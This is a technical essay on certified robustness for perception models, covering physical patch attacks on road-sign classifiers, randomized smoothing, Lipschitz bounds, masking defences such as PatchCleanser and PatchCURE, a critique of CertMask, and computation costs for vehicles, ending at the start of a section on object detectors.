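# Open problems in certified robustness for perception models

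## What a robustness certificate claims

Perception models are neural networks that turn camera images into a description of a scene, such as a label for a traffic sign, a box around a pedestrian, or a class for every pixel of a road. Deliberate changes to an image, often small ones, can make such a network return a wrong description, and researchers call an image altered for that purpose an adversarial example. Work on certified robustness tries to rule out these failures by mathematical proof instead of testing. Most of its results concern image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, while vehicles and robots need much more than a single label.

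### A stop sign with stickers

In the standard example of a physical attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Their classifier, which distinguished 17 types of American road sign, labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph. They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Without the stickers, it recognised the sign in every frame. They designed the stickers with full access to the network's weights, optimising one pattern over many views of the sign so that it would work from different viewpoints.

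The experiment has limits. The team trained its own network on public data and cropped the sign from each frame by hand before classifying it. When they cropped at random instead, the attack still produced the intended label about 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind about 90% of the time.

What would a defence have to achieve here? Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2023), a survey of the field, put it in a notation that fits every perception task. F is the perception model, a function from images to outputs. O(x) is the desired output for the image x, in this case "stop sign". A(x) is the attack set: all the altered images that the defender assumes an attacker can produce from the clean image x. The attacker looks for some x′ in A(x) with F(x′) ≠ O(x), and the defender wants

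F(x′) = O(x) for all x′ in A(x).

A certificate is a proof, for one input x, that this statement (or some other stated property of the output) holds under every attack in the declared set. The difficulty is covering every attack. For example, an attacker may be allowed to repaint a square 16 pixels wide in an ordinary colour image. The square holds 768 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are more than 10^1849 possible paintings for each position of the square. That is too many to test one by one, so a proof has to handle them all at once.

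The proof usually shows only that the output stays constant, F(x′) = F(x). Researchers check separately whether F(x) is correct by comparing it with the label in a test set. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explicitly limits its theory to robustness and assumes that the model classifies the clean image correctly. The usual summary figure, certified accuracy, combines robustness and correctness. It is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the defender also has a certificate for the declared attack set. If certified accuracy is 49%, the other 51% of test images have no guarantee of a correct output under these attacks. The figure describes only the test set and gives no guarantee for a new image from the camera.

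An image without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable to attack. Exact methods determine whether a successful attack exists, but they have not scaled beyond moderately sized networks. Conservative methods can prove that no successful attack exists, but they may fail to do so even when the image is safe.

### Tests, clean accuracy and calibration

Three other kinds of evidence can pass for a certificate.

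The most common is survival of tested attacks. A defence that has withstood some list of attacks has empirical robustness, which shows only that those attacks failed. Yatsura (2024), in *Towards Efficient Black-Box Robustness Evaluation and Certifying Robustness against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, explains that an attack gives an upper bound on a model's true robustness, because a stronger attack may still be found, while a certificate gives a lower bound. The difference matters in practice because researchers have repeatedly broken published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence, and they continue to do so. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing patch defences for object detectors, although some designs held up relatively well. A valid certificate holds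 against every attack in A(x), including adaptive ones, because the proof covers them all.

Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unattacked images, is no substitute either. The stop-sign classifier had 91% accuracy on its test set and recognised every clean frame of the film, but it still failed once the stickers were added. Clean accuracy does limit certified accuracy, because a model cannot be certifiably right on an image that it gets wrong unattacked. It also matters in its own right. Xiang and colleagues point out that a car whose defence lowers clean accuracy by ten points makes unsafe moves even when nobody is attacking it.

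The third is conformal calibration, in which an engineer uses held-out data to set a threshold that a stated share of future data of the same kind will pass. For example, the engineer might set a safety margin around predicted boxes wide enough to contain the true object in 90% of cases. This is a real mathematical guarantee, and people can confuse it with a certificate because it is called a guarantee. But the 90% is an average over images that resemble the held-out ones. An attacker produces images that don't resemble them, so conformal calibration by itself gives no protection against an attacker.

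### Recovering the answer or raising an alarm

A certificate can guarantee either recovery or attack detection, which is weaker. Under certified recovery, the defended model still returns the correct output under attack, so it outputs "stop sign" even with the stickers on the sign. Under certified attack detection, the defended model either returns the correct output or raises an alert. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) formalises the difference with a second function v that decides whether to warn. For every x′ in A(x), recovery requires F(x′) = F(x), while attack detection requires only that v(x′) gives a warning whenever F(x′) ≠ F(x).

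The weaker guarantee is easier to prove, but something else must then handle the alert by discarding the image or passing it to a fallback procedure. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies frequent use of the fallback as the weakness of this approach. An attacker can also exploit this weakness deliberately, because the definition doesn't rule out a sticker that triggers the alert every time. This may be tolerable for a program that filters uploaded photographs, but for a car approaching a junction it depends entirely on how the car responds to the alert.

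In late 2022 Xiang and colleagues found that three published defences had reported their clean performance without counting false alarms on clean images as errors. In *CrossCert*, Zhou and colleagues propose a stricter "unwavering" certificate, which guarantees that every attacked version of an image gets the right label and raises no alert. They certified up to 44.68% of images this way on ImageNet, the field's main image benchmark.

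### Faint changes everywhere, or any change in one place

The guarantee depends on A(x), and the literature mostly uses two families of attack set.

The older family allows small changes everywhere. Each colour value is scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An ℓ2 ball of radius r contains all images for which the square root of the sum of the attacker's squared changes to these values is at most r. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r contains all images in which no value changes by more than r. Both describe faint noise spread over the picture, which a human might not notice.

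The other family allows arbitrary changes in one region. In a patch attack the attacker chooses a small connected region, typically a square, and may give its pixels any valid values, but must leave the rest of the image alone. As a formula,

x′ = (1 − P)·x + P·x″,

where P is a mask that equals 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside, x″ is any image whatever, and the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. The declaration consists of the list of regions from which P may come.

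Patches are closer than faint noise on every pixel to what an attacker can do in the street. Without access to the camera, an attacker could add such noise only by repainting the whole scene, including the background, and Eykholt and colleagues note that a camera may not register changes that small. A sticker is visible, but it is cheap and confined to one place. Neither kind of change is a special case of the other, so a proof of robustness to one generally doesn't guarantee robustness to the other.

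### Randomized smoothing

The ℓ2 ball has a well-understood certificate. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier f by a new one, g, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. The noise is Gaussian: it adds to every colour value an independent random number with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tight form of the guarantee. If the winning label has probability at least p under the noise, with p above one half, then g returns that label for every image within ℓ2 distance

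R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function (CDF). It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.75 becomes about 0.67.

The proof bounds how far the winning label's share can fall when an attacker shifts the image by δ, which shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that give the winning label the share p before the shift, the share falls most for the one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the shift. This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < R. The proof does not depend on the internal workings of f, which is why the method scales to large networks.

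Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. A smoothing certificate is therefore a proof with a small stated failure probability, whereas most patch certificates are deterministic.

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17. Turning one colour channel of one pixel from black to white changes a single value by 1, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, far outside the ball, so the certificate does not cover even a one-pixel patch. If only one channel of one pixel changes, the certificate covers a change of up to about 43 levels out of 255.

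A more confident classifier would not be enough in this example. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 samples and the same 0.1% failure probability, the formula caps the certified radius at about 0.95 even if every noisy copy receives the same label. More noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 67% clean accuracy. Doubling the noise let them certify 37% of the images at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0, but clean accuracy fell to 57%. For radius 3.0 they had to double the noise again, which reduced certified accuracy to 12% and clean accuracy to 44%.

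An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is just large enough to include changing one color channel of one pixel from 0 to 1. Changing a 16×16-pixel square from black to white in all three channels has an ℓ2 norm of √768, or about 27.7, which is about nine times the largest of these radii.

The classifier may still withstand the pixel change, but the certificate gives no assurance either way. A better proof would not help without more information about f, because Cohen and colleagues showed that if only f's label probabilities under the noise are known, the set of certifiable changes is exactly the ℓ2 ball. Other noise distributions give other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric variants that certify regions stretched more in some directions than in others. The one-pixel example is not a fair criticism of smoothing, which its inventors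 never offered as a patch defence. It does show that the phrase "certified robust" is incomplete without a stated attack set.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound, which limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input, can also certify this kind of ball. A function h has the bound L if ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs. Suppose each class score of a classifier has the bound L and the top score leads the runner-up by m. A change δ can lower the top score by at most L‖δ‖ and raise any other score by at most the same amount, so the label cannot change while ‖δ‖ is below m/(2L). With a lead of 2, the certified radius is 1 if L is 1 and 0.01 if L is 100.

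The certificate depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, L. For expressive networks, computable bounds on L over the whole input space tend to be very loose, and computing an exact local bound around one image is intractable in general. Designers therefore train networks to keep L small. According to *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), such methods can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they work with fewer architectures and often certify smaller radii.

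The two routes are closely related, because smoothing in effect gives a network a known Lipschitz bound by adding noise to its input. Let p(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that receive the winning label. Then the function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has the Lipschitz bound 1/σ for any underlying network. Its value starts at Φ⁻¹(p) and can fall by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The label is safe until the value reaches 0, which recovers the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

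### The state of the field in 2023

Xiang and colleagues counted 17 certified patch defences published in a little over three years. Fourteen were for image classification, two for object detection and one for semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class. The best classifier defence, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the image with masks and compares the resulting labels. It lost only about 1% of clean accuracy on ImageNet.

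They list four limitations of the 17 defences. The strongest needed 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model; Xiang and colleagues put PatchCleanser at about 40 times in the slides for their talk. All 17 relied on one or more of three techniques: masking, restricting each partial prediction to a small part of the image, and propagating numerical bounds through the network. Most dealt only with classification, but a vehicle also has to detect and track objects, segment the scene, locate itself and often read three-dimensional point clouds. Most also certified against only one small patch, covering for example 2% of the pixels, but an attacker can put up several patches, and any patch fills more of the image as the car drives towards it.

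They also asked how to get from a certified perception model to a certified driving system, in which sensing, perception and planning interact. No defence on the list addressed this question. They did not know whether certifying the whole system would be easier, because one module can stand in for another, or harder, because the system is more complex. They still hoped that certified robustness would become a standard for designing and manufacturing vehicles that rely on AI.

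### From certificate to protected system

Such a standard would rest on the inference that a system is protected against physical attacks because its model has a certificate, and this inference requires five premises.

Premise 1: The defender can compute the certificate at the image size and speed that the system needs.

Premise 2: The certified property is the one that the system needs from its perception task.

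Premise 3: The certificate covers all the outputs on which the system relies, together and over time.

Premise 4: Real attacks lie inside the declared attack set.

Premise 5: The operator learns something from the certificate about the image that the camera has actually delivered.

If any of these premises fails, the certificate is still true, but the conclusion no longer follows. This can easily happen with the stop sign, even if its classifier had a certificate against every small square patch. A laboratory can spend 110 seconds on a test image, but the defended model must also run on the road, and forty runs of the network per frame is a heavy load for a computer that has to react in time (premise 1). The classifier worked on crops cut out by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign first, and a certified label for the crop doesn't help if the detector never produces a crop (premise 2).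 The car also acts on a sequence of frames and on more than the sign's label, so guarantees for one output in some of the frames may not guarantee anything about its braking (premise 3).

The case is even clearer for premise 4. Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers in separate places on a sign, and in another version covered its whole face with a printed poster, which succeeded in every frame of the drive-by video. A certificate for one small square covers neither attack. The defender could declare a larger attack set, but this makes premise 1 harder to satisfy. Zhou and colleagues note in *MRCert* that a masking defence needs combinations of four masks instead of two to recover the label when there are two patches instead of one.

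Premise 5 gets the least attention, perhaps because it is easy to miss in benchmarks, where the clean image x and its label O(x) are both known. A car on the road has no label and only one image, which may be x or already x′. A certificate computed for that image shows that the model's output would stay the same under further changes, but that output may already be wrong. For this reason, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet amount to security.

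## How patch certificates are computed for image classifiers, and what they cost

Whether premise 1 holds depends on how much computation two easily confused tasks require. The car runs the defended model on every frame, while the developer runs a program in the laboratory to work out which images in a labelled test set have a certificate. A defence can require little computation for one task and a lot for the other.

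The usual benchmark uses 224×224-pixel ImageNet images and lets the attacker replace one 32×32-pixel square, about 2% of the image. The square can be in any of 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions. Researchers have found three ways to account for every position and every choice of pixel values with a feasible amount of computation.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation replaces the attacked image with a set of intervals. Each colour value inside the patch gets the interval [0, 1], since the attacker can choose it freely, while the known values outside the patch get single-point intervals. The program then computes the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the first layer could take, and repeats this layer by layer. If a layer computes z = Wx + b and the intervals for x have midpoints c and half-widths r, the intervals for z have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is the entrywise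 absolute value of W. The last layer gives an interval of possible scores for each class. If the lower end for the true class is above the upper end for every other class, no change to the pixels in that patch can change the label.

Interval arithmetic is imprecise because it ignores how values move together. If two neurons copy the same pixel, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and in an ordinary deep network the final intervals are too wide to prove anything, so the developer has to train the network to keep them narrow.

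Chiang and colleagues did this in 2019 and obtained the first certificates against patches. According to the survey by Xiang and colleagues, training took an extremely large amount of computation, and the extra objective made it hard to reach good clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes, the defence had 47.8% clean and 30.8% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) lists the defence as computationally infeasible on ImageNet. The obstacle is training, since the trained classifier is a plain network that needs only one forward pass per image.

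### Small receptive fields and voting

The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can influence it. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, it measures 483×483 pixels, which is larger than the whole image, so a patch anywhere can influence every feature. Defences with small receptive fields prevent this by making many partial predictions, each from a small window of the image, and combining them by vote.

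The certificate is computed by counting votes. If a patch can change at most Δ votes, the worst case is that it moves all of them from the true class to the runner-up. This reduces the true class's lead by 2Δ, so the patch cannot change the label if the original lead was larger than 2Δ.

Δ depends on the patch size, the window size and the window spacing. If windows of side r start every s pixels, a patch of side p meets at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ of them along each axis. With 17-pixel windows that start 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch touches up to 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 windows, so the true class must lead by more than 72 votes. With 33-pixel windows at the same spacing, the patch touches up to 64 of 576, and the lead must exceed 128 votes.

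Small windows therefore make the proof easier, but they also make the picture harder to recognise, since a 17-pixel window on a dog may show only fur. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss on undefended networks. ResNet-50 had 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet. BagNet, a variant with small receptive fields, had 74.7% with 45-pixel windows, 73.0% with 33-pixel windows and 67.3% with 17-pixel windows. *PATCHCURE* also tested BagNet inside PatchGuard, a 2020 defence that adds a masking step to the aggregation. Going from 45-pixel to 17-pixel windows raised PatchGuard's certified accuracy from 16.0% to 27.6% and lowered its clean accuracy from 67.9% to 60.4%.

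Running time depends on how the defence obtains its local views. BagNet computes them all in one pass, so PatchGuard is nearly as fast as an undefended network, but in its original form it had only 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy. De-randomized smoothing, also from 2020, runs the network on one strip of the image at a time with the rest blanked out, which takes dozens or hundreds of passes. Later versions use vision transformers, which cut the image into tiles and learn which tiles to relate to each other. ECViT, the most accurate of them, reached 78.6% clean and 41.7% certified accuracy but processed little more than two images per second.

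### Masks that cover every patch

A defender who knew where the patch was could blank it out and classify the rest of the image. Because the location is unknown, masking defences try masks everywhere. The earliest, Minority Reports (2020), slides a mask over the image and raises an alert if the masked predictions disagree, which gives certified attack detection. PatchCleanser extends the idea to certified recovery and works with any classifier.

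It starts from a covering mask set, a fixed set of masks such that every allowed patch lies wholly under at least one of them. For an image of side n, a patch of side p and k masks per axis, the masks start every s pixels and have side m, where

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1.

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the stride s is ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and the mask side m is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. Along each axis, the masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last mask starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it ends at the edge of the picture. The mask at 0 covers any patch that starts at pixel 32 or earlier, the mask at 33 covers any patch that starts between 33 and 65, and so on. Combining the six positions on each axis gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture.

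PatchCleanser classifies the picture once under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, it returns the shared label and stops. On an attacked picture, the predictions may disagree. A majority vote is then unreliable, because for most patch positions only one mask hides the patch completely, and the attacker may control the other 35 predictions.

To settle the disagreement, PatchCleanser runs a second round. It takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, keeps it in place, and adds every mask in the set in turn. If the label stays the same under all the second masks, PatchCleanser returns it. Otherwise, it discards that prediction. If it discards every minority prediction, it returns the majority label.

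Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes the network predict "speed limit" under 35 of 36 masks, and only the mask that hides the patch gives "stop sign". PatchCleanser keeps that mask in place and adds each of the others, one at a time. Because the patch stays hidden, the second mask covers only clean parts of the image. If the network is robust to this extra masking, it still predicts "stop sign" each time.

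The certificate makes that tolerance precise. A classifier F has two-mask correctness on a clean image x with label y if

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all masks m₀ and m₁ in the set,

where ⊙ m means that the mask m blanks out its part of the picture. The two masks may coincide, so the condition includes all single masks. If it holds, PatchCleanser returns y under every allowed attack. The proof rests on one fact: once a mask hides the patch, the attacked picture and the clean picture are identical. It then goes through the three ways in which the procedure can end.

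- If all predictions in the first round agree, at least one of them comes from a mask that hides the patch. That prediction is y, so the common label is y.
- If a minority prediction survives the second round, one of the second masks hid the patch. The prediction under that pair of masks is y, so the surviving label is y.
- If PatchCleanser returns the majority label, suppose that label is wrong. The mask that hides the patch gives y, so y was a minority prediction. Two-mask correctness means that it would have survived every second mask, and PatchCleanser would already have returned it. The majority label therefore can't be wrong.

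The proof never mentions the content of the patch, so it covers every painting at once.

### The 666 pairs

To certify one image, the developer checks 666 masked versions of it, 630 with two different masks and 36 with one. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images therefore takes at most 33.3 million forward passes. Xiang and colleagues measured roughly 190 images per second for an undefended vision transformer on a workstation graphics card. At that speed the passes take about two days, which is acceptable for work done once in a laboratory.

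The car doesn't have to check the pairs. It needs 36 passes when all predictions agree, and 36 more for each minority prediction it examines. An attacker can increase the number of passes by making the masked predictions disagree, and in the worst case the car must evaluate all 666 versions. Xiang and colleagues also offer a procedure that avoids this. It takes two masks with different predictions, applies both together, and discards one of them according to the new prediction. Under two-mask correctness, the mask that hides the patch is never discarded in such a comparison. Each comparison removes one mask, so 36 masks need at most 35 comparisons and 71 passes in total. The certificates are the same, and only clean accuracy is slightly lower.

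On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer has 62.1% certified accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with 84.8% clean accuracy for the undefended network. It takes 672 milliseconds per image, while the undefended network takes 16.7. Using four masks reduces the time to 79 milliseconds, but each mask then has to be 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the image. Certified accuracy falls to 44.3% and clean accuracy to 82.7%.

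Xiang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with patches optimised against the undefended network. PatchCleanser still classified 69.9% of them correctly, and 63.6% had certificates. The defence's true robustness on these pictures lies between the two figures, so a tighter proof for the same defence could add at most about six points to its certified accuracy. Certification also varied widely between classes. Every test picture of a hamster had a certificate, compared with only 4% of those of screens.

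### Splitting the network

PatchCURE combines the two designs by splitting a network in two. The early layers have small receptive fields and run once per image, so a patch corrupts only a limited block of their output. PatchCURE applies PatchCleanser's masks to this intermediate output instead of the image, so only the later layers run once per mask. The two-mask proof still applies, with the block of corrupted features in place of the patch.

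The developer chooses where to divide the network. A late split leaves little to repeat and is fast. If the split comes before the first layer, the method turns into PatchCleanser. Xiang and colleagues measured a range of splits in a transformer with 12 attention layers, against the 32-pixel patch and on a single workstation graphics card:

| System | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second | Time per image |
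|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended transformer | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 | 7.5 ms |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 | 10.3 ms |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 | 21.1 ms |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 | 32.4 ms |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 | 82.7 ms |
| PatchCleanser, robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 | 460.6 ms |

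PatchCleanser's accuracy is slightly lower here than in its own paper because the comparison excludes extra training data.

The fastest version of PatchCURE has about 5 points lower clean accuracy than the undefended network and 17 points lower certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. Moving the split from layer 12 to layer 6 recovers most of the clean accuracy but only about 3 points of the certified accuracy, and reduces the speed to less than a fifth. Recovering the remaining 14 points reduces the speed by another factor of 16. The fastest version is also the most sensitive to larger patches, because its early layers process strips that span the full height of the image.

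### Does a single round of masks suffice?

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) claims that the second round of masking is unnecessary. It reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for the 2% patch, with certified accuracy 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's. It also reports that computation grows only linearly with the number of masks.

CertMask covers every patch position k times instead of once, with k = 6 in the main experiments, and classifies the image under each mask. If all predictions agree, it returns the shared label. If they disagree and one label occurs exactly k times, it returns that label, assuming those votes come from the k masks that hide the patch. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

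This rule does not guarantee recovery. In the stop sign example, suppose the patch makes the network predict "speed limit" whenever the patch is visible. The six masks that hide it give "stop sign", and the rule works. But if a seventh mask hides enough of the patch for the network to recognise the sign, "stop sign" gets seven votes. No label then has exactly six, so the rule falls back on the majority label, which is "speed limit". An attacker could also try to give another label exactly six votes, and the rule has no way to choose between two such labels.

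These failures can occur even if the network classifies the clean picture correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, because they depend on its predictions for masked pictures in which part of the patch is still visible, and correct predictions on the clean picture don't constrain those. The four theorems in *CertMask* state when a mask covers a patch, how many masks are needed to cover every position once or k times, and how close one of the proposed layouts comes to the minimum, but none shows that the vote returns the true label.

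A single round of masking is enough for certified attack detection. If the clean image keeps its correct label under every mask, at least one prediction will still be correct under attack. The predictions then either all agree on the correct label or disagree, in which case the system can raise an alert. Minority Reports uses this certificate, for which Xiang and colleagues report 74.3% on ImageNet with a vision transformer. ViP, another transformer defence, reaches 74.6%, and ScaleCert, which looks for traces of the patch in a few important neurons of the early layers, reaches 55.4%.

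CertMask's 75.5% is close to the best of these. But Minority Reports has a clean accuracy of only 74.3%, because it raises a false alarm whenever the masked predictions for a clean image disagree. CertMask has a certified accuracy typical of systems that may refuse to answer, yet its clean accuracy is that of a system that always answers. I would read the 75.5% as certified attack detection at best, so comparing it with PatchCleanser's 62.1% is misleading.

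The cost claim needs a similar correction. The cost is linear in the number of masks, but the number of masks is large. For the 2% patch Lyu and colleagues use masks of side 48 and get sixfold coverage from three overlapping masks along one axis and two along the other. Their formula then gives

⌈3 · 224/(48 − 32)⌉ × ⌈2 · 224/(48 − 32)⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

That is 1,176 forward passes per image. In the worked example, PatchCleanser needs 36 passes when the predictions agree, and there are only 666 masked versions in total. Lyu and colleagues give no measured running times. PatchCleanser's contest between masks, from 2021, also ran in linear time and came with a proof of recovery.

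One of CertMask's two layouts repeats each mask six times. A deterministic network produces the same output each time, so the repetition adds no information. Consistent with this, sixfold repetition and single coverage have the same reported clean accuracy (82.0%) and certified accuracy (78.6%) for a 3% patch.

### Thirty frames a second

The survey by Xiang and colleagues found that the strongest defences need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model, and PatchCleanser is still in that range. In the PatchCURE comparison, PatchCleanser's robust setting needs 68 times as many arithmetic operations as the undefended transformer and processes about a ninetieth as many images per second. PatchCURE's fastest version needs almost no extra arithmetic, so the range no longer covers every useful defence, only those with the highest certified accuracy.

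A vehicle camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. PatchCURE fits comfortably within that limit with the split after layer 12 or layer 9, and only just fits with the split after layer 6. PatchCleanser's fast setting takes two and a half times as long as the limit allows. Its robust setting could handle about one frame in 14, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel more than six metres before the result was ready. CertMask's 1,176 passes would take about six seconds on the same card.

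These figures are for one small picture and one classifier on a workstation card, which Xiang and colleagues consider closer to a cloud server than to an embedded device. A vehicle may have several higher-resolution cameras, and other programs also use its processor. However, the masked predictions in one round don't depend on each other, so several processors can compute them in parallel. Xiang and colleagues also suggest defending only some frames, but then the undefended frames have no guarantee.

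For classification, then, premise 1 holds if certificates for a little under half of the test images are enough for the system. If the system needs them for 60%, it fails on a single card of this kind.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Weakening the guarantee also saves computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) does this for randomized smoothing by replacing the certificate with a proxy, a test that approves or rejects a prediction after one forward pass. For example, the proxy might approve a prediction whenever the model's top score exceeds a threshold λ.

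They set the threshold λ on held-out images by a form of conformal calibration, then add a safety margin derived from smoothing so that the threshold also holds under attack. In one version of the method, an attack of ℓ2 size r can raise an average false-approval rate from Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ) to at most α, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the rate on clean held-out images must stay below about 2.7%.

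On ImageNet with these settings, full smoothing used 2,000 passes per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 for the certificate, and certified 70.1% of the predictions. The proxy approved 56.1% using 51 passes, 50 to choose the label and one for the check. That is more passes than PatchCleanser uses when its predictions agree. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested running the full certificate only when the proxy rejects a prediction. This combination used 829 passes on average and approved 72.4% of the predictions. It could approve more than full smoothing certified because an approval by the proxy is not a proof.

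Unlike an ordinary certificate, which holds for one particular input, the proxy only guarantees that

P(the attack has changed the label and the proxy approves it) ≤ α,

where the probability is an average over clean inputs, held-out sets and the random noise. This is weaker in several ways.

The guarantee does not apply to any particular image or class. If 4% of the images show stop signs and α is 5%, an attacker who targets only stop signs can get a wrong label approved for every one of them without violating the guarantee.

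The bound is also a share of all inputs, not of the approved ones. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, a 5% bound allows errors in about 9% of the approvals. The guarantee averages over held-out sets as well, so the threshold from a developer's particular set may have an error rate above the bound.

The bound holds only if the clean inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out images. The attacker may alter every input within the ℓ2 ball, but the bound no longer holds if the attacker can also choose the clean inputs, for example by submitting the same vulnerable image repeatedly.

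This trade-off may be reasonable for a service that processes millions of unrelated pictures and can tolerate a known error rate. It is less suitable for a car, where the errors could all fall on the same sign. The ℓ2 ball is also far too small to include the changes a sticker makes to an image. To use the method against patches, a developer would need a smoothing scheme whose bounds cover them.

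### Is the trade-off a law?

Xiang and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between certified robustness, clean accuracy and computation, and leave open how far better methods could improve it.

Some limits on certified accuracy apply to every classifier. Suppose two clean pictures from different classes differ only inside one 32-pixel square. An attacker can paint the same content into that square in both, making the pictures identical. Any classifier then gives them the same label and is wrong about at least one, so no defence can certify recovery for both originals, however much computation it uses. Pictures of small objects come close to this case, and PatchCleanser has lower certified accuracy on them. This argument limits only certified accuracy and doesn't imply that a defence has to be slow or lose clean accuracy.

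The highest achievable certified accuracy also seems to be some way above present results. With PatchCleanser's masks, about 74% of ImageNet test images keep the right label when any one mask is applied, but only about 62% keep it when any two are applied. A defender who knew where the patch was would need only one mask, so the 12-point gap comes from not knowing the location, at least for this method and this network.

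There is stronger evidence that much of the trade-off between accuracy and speed comes from present methods. Xiang and colleagues gave PatchGuard the same kind of transformer with small receptive fields that PatchCURE uses. In one configuration, PatchGuard certified 29.9% of images at 189 images per second. PatchCURE, which uses double masking instead of PatchGuard's aggregation, certified 47.1% at 182 images per second, and its clean accuracy was about one percentage point higher.

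Training can have a similar effect. When Xiang and colleagues blanked out random squares in the training images, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy with a ResNet rose from 41.6% to 53.0%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, and the defended model ran no slower.

Nobody has eliminated the extra computation that repeated masking requires in a network with large receptive fields. Every feature in such a network may depend on every pixel, so each new mask requires another forward pass. One open question in the survey is whether a network could approximate the masked predictions with less computation. A certificate would need a proven bound on the approximation error, and I know of no proof that this is impossible. In the PatchCURE comparison, however, no system with more than 60% certified accuracy processed more than about two images per second.

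## What it means for an object detector to be certified

A certificate for a classifier covers a single output, the label. A car also needs an object detector to locate and count signs, cyclists and pedestrians. Whether premise 2 holds for detection depends on which property a certificate guarantees, and published certificates guarantee quite different properties.

### From one label to a list of boxes

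An object detector returns a list of boxes with no fixed length or order. Each box has four coordinates, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Most detectors first propose far more boxes than there are objects, then drop every box whose score is below a threshold. They then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it strongly, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

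Thresholding and non-maximum suppression make proofs harder because a limit on how much the scores can change does not by itself limit how much the list of boxes can change. With a threshold of 0.5, an attacker can remove a box with a score of 0.51 by lowering the score by 0.02. Non-maximum suppression can also delete a true box if a false box with a high score overlaps it.

The classifier's condition, F(x′) = O(x), is also too strict here, because a box that shifts by one pixel would violate it. Researchers instead count a box as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. They usually measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, and the usual threshold is 0.5. For example, boxes with areas of 6 and 9 that share an area of 1 have an IoU of 1/14.

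A detector's recall is the share of true objects that it finds, and its precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Lowering the score threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so benchmarks report average precision (AP), which averages precision over levels of recall.

### Four ways to fail

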